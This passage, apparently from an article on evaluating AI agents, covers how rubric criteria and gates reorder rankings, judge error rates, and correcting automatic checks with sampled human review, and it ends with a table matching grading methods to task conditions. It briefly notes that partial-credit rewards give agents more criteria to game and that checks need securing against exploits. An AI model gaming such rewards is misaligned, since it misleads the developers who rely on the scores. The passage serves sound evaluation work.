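The choice of criteria can also change a ranking. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, the Codex harness rose from fourth place to first. The top four harnesses had been within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so a small change in scores was enough to reorder them.

A criterion's label can also mislead, since some safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires that the plan keep a child's school pickup covered. A plan that doesn't mention the pickup fails, and 422 of 531 runs failed this criterion. Koc and colleagues found that six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks fail answers for omissions like this. An evaluator who wants to count dangerous actions needs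 narrower criteria.

Every additional gate also gives the grader another chance to fail a good run. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect run with eight criteria fails 22% of the time, and one with 20 criteria fails 46% of the time. In ShellBench, people disagreed with 16 of 80 "fail" verdicts on individual criteria, and six of 40 unchanged submissions got both a pass and a fail when the judge graded them repeatedly.

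The table below shows how each rule ranks the two runs. The gates without branches apply to the ten-point rubric, in which the answer is worth one point.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores side by side | pass, 0.56 | fail, 1.00 | Neither |
| Weighted sum, outcome worth 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 | A |
| Weighted sum, outcome worth 20% | 0.64 | 0.80 | B |
| Gate on the answer | 0.60 | 0 | A |
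| Gate on the correction for thousands of tests | 0 | 0.90 | B |
| Gates on both | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Gates within branches, as in *CAP* | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| All-or-nothing | fail | fail | Tie |

Which order is right depends, as before, on whether someone will act on this one result or is choosing an agent for later work.

### Correcting an automatic check with a small sample

An evaluator can combine cheap automatic grading with human judgment without paying people to read every run. Suppose an automatic check passes 240 of 400 runs, and there is enough money for 80 human reviews. The evaluator draws 40 passes and 40 fails at random, and people grade them without seeing the check's verdicts. They find that 32 of the 40 passes hold up and that the check wrongly failed 4 of the 40 fails. The corrected success rate weights the two results by the size of each group:

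$$\hat{p} = 0.6 \times \frac{32}{40} + 0.4 \times \frac{4}{40} = 0.52$$

The check's own figure was 0.60. The standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{40} + \frac{0.4^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{40} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 \times (0.8-0.1)^2}{400}} \approx 0.046$$

The first two terms come from reviewing only some of the passes and fails. The third comes from having only 400 runs, since another 400 would have produced a slightly different pass rate.

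If the evaluator ignored the check and reviewed 80 runs at random, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48/80}$, or about 0.056. Reducing it to 0.046 with random sampling alone would take about 119 reviews. The check saves 39 reviews because it has already separated most of the good runs from the bad ones, and a more accurate check would save more.

Reviewing 53 passes and 27 fails would be slightly better than an even split, reducing the standard error to 0.044, because the passes are the larger group and have more mixed results. The evaluator can't know the best split beforehand, but can review ten runs from each group and then decide how to divide the rest.

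The estimate is better for judging how good one agent is than for comparing two. Its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 61%. If a second agent had the same standard error, the two agents' measured rates would have to differ by about 13 points before the evaluator could be reasonably sure which was better. Each agent also needs its own sample, since the check's error rates vary between agents.

Reviewers need to know what counts as a good run. A reviewer who checks only the reported gene would accept Run A, but one who checks whether the analysis supports the claim would reject it. Reviewers can answer both questions in one reading, which gives the evaluator two corrected rates for little more work than one. Reviewers also benefit from seeing the evidence behind each automatic verdict, which Claw-Eval (Ye et al.) stores with every rubric item.

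*FrontierPhysics* went further and had experts review all 168 runs of one GPT-6 Astra configuration. The original grading had passed 25 runs, and the experts found nine more that should have passed. Those nine were only 6% of the 143 fails, but correcting them raised the success rate by more than a third, from 14.9% to 20.2%. When most runs fail, an evaluator should therefore devote more of the reviews to fails. Even then, a random sample of 40 fails would have contained only two or three of the nine errors on average, so the corrected success rate would have been a rough estimate.

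### Matching the method to the task

Zhu and colleagues found that faults in benchmark tasks and checks can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Checking one intermediate result can sometimes fix such a fault with less work than a full process rubric would take.

*Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide by the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example in which the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene. The agent then uses the curves to report a ratio that indicates defects in the material. A script that only read off the peak heights got the expected ratio in all eight tasks, so a check on the ratio alone would have given it full marks. Hugging Face added a check on the fitted values for each peak. Code can make both checks, and neither requires a judgment about how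 the agent worked.

In the same project, trajectories helped explain failures. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs. It left no result file in 11 of them and produced a bad fit in the other two. Someone who saw only the scores might have tried to improve the model's curve fitting.

According to Anthropic, if a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. If an agent always passes a set of tasks, the set can't be used to measure improvement, but it can still be used to check whether a new version has become worse at those tasks. A high average can hide inconsistency. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, which matters if customers depend on it.

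*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research that uses rubrics directly as training rewards. All-or-nothing grading would give a weak agent almost no successes to learn from. Partial credit rewards progress, but it also gives the agent more criteria to game. A sensible compromise is to give partial credit only for intermediate results that code can verify.

More than one row of the table below can apply to the same evaluation. The gene task has a known answer and several sound analyses, so an outcome check on every run and a few criteria for chokepoints would be enough for most purposes. If harm is possible, the gates on harmful actions should stay in place whichever other rows apply, because a correct result doesn't restore a deleted record or reverse a wrong payment.

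| Condition | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable answer or test exists | Outcome check on every run, plus human review of some passes and fails | The check costs little to repeat, and the reviews correct its errors |
| No reliable answer or test exists | Expert rubric for the result and the main decisions, with scores reported as quality and not as correctness | A good process doesn't guarantee a correct result |
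| Success is near zero | Partial credit for subtasks, and human review of every pass and a sample of fails | Pass rates barely separate the agents, and a few grading errors can change them a lot |
| Success is near certain | Outcome check repeated on each new version, and human review of every fail | Most recorded fails may be grading errors, while real ones reveal new faults |
| Harm can occur on the way | Coded gates on the action log, with a judge or person for violations that code can't detect | A correct final state can hide a harmful action |
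| Many routes are valid | Outcome check, with process criteria only for chokepoints and stated rules | A detailed rubric would penalise sound routes that its author didn't foresee |
| Only an approved procedure is acceptable | Compliance checklist, with gates for the essential steps | Leaving the procedure is itself a failure |
| Developers will train on the scores | Outcome check secured against exploits, partial credit that code can verify, and human grades kept out of training | Training reinforces any error that raises the score |
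| There are few runs | People grade every run against a rubric | Each run gives more information, and the total cost stays manageable |
| There are many runs | Code or a tested model judge grades every run, and people grade a random sample | Human grading costs grow with every run |
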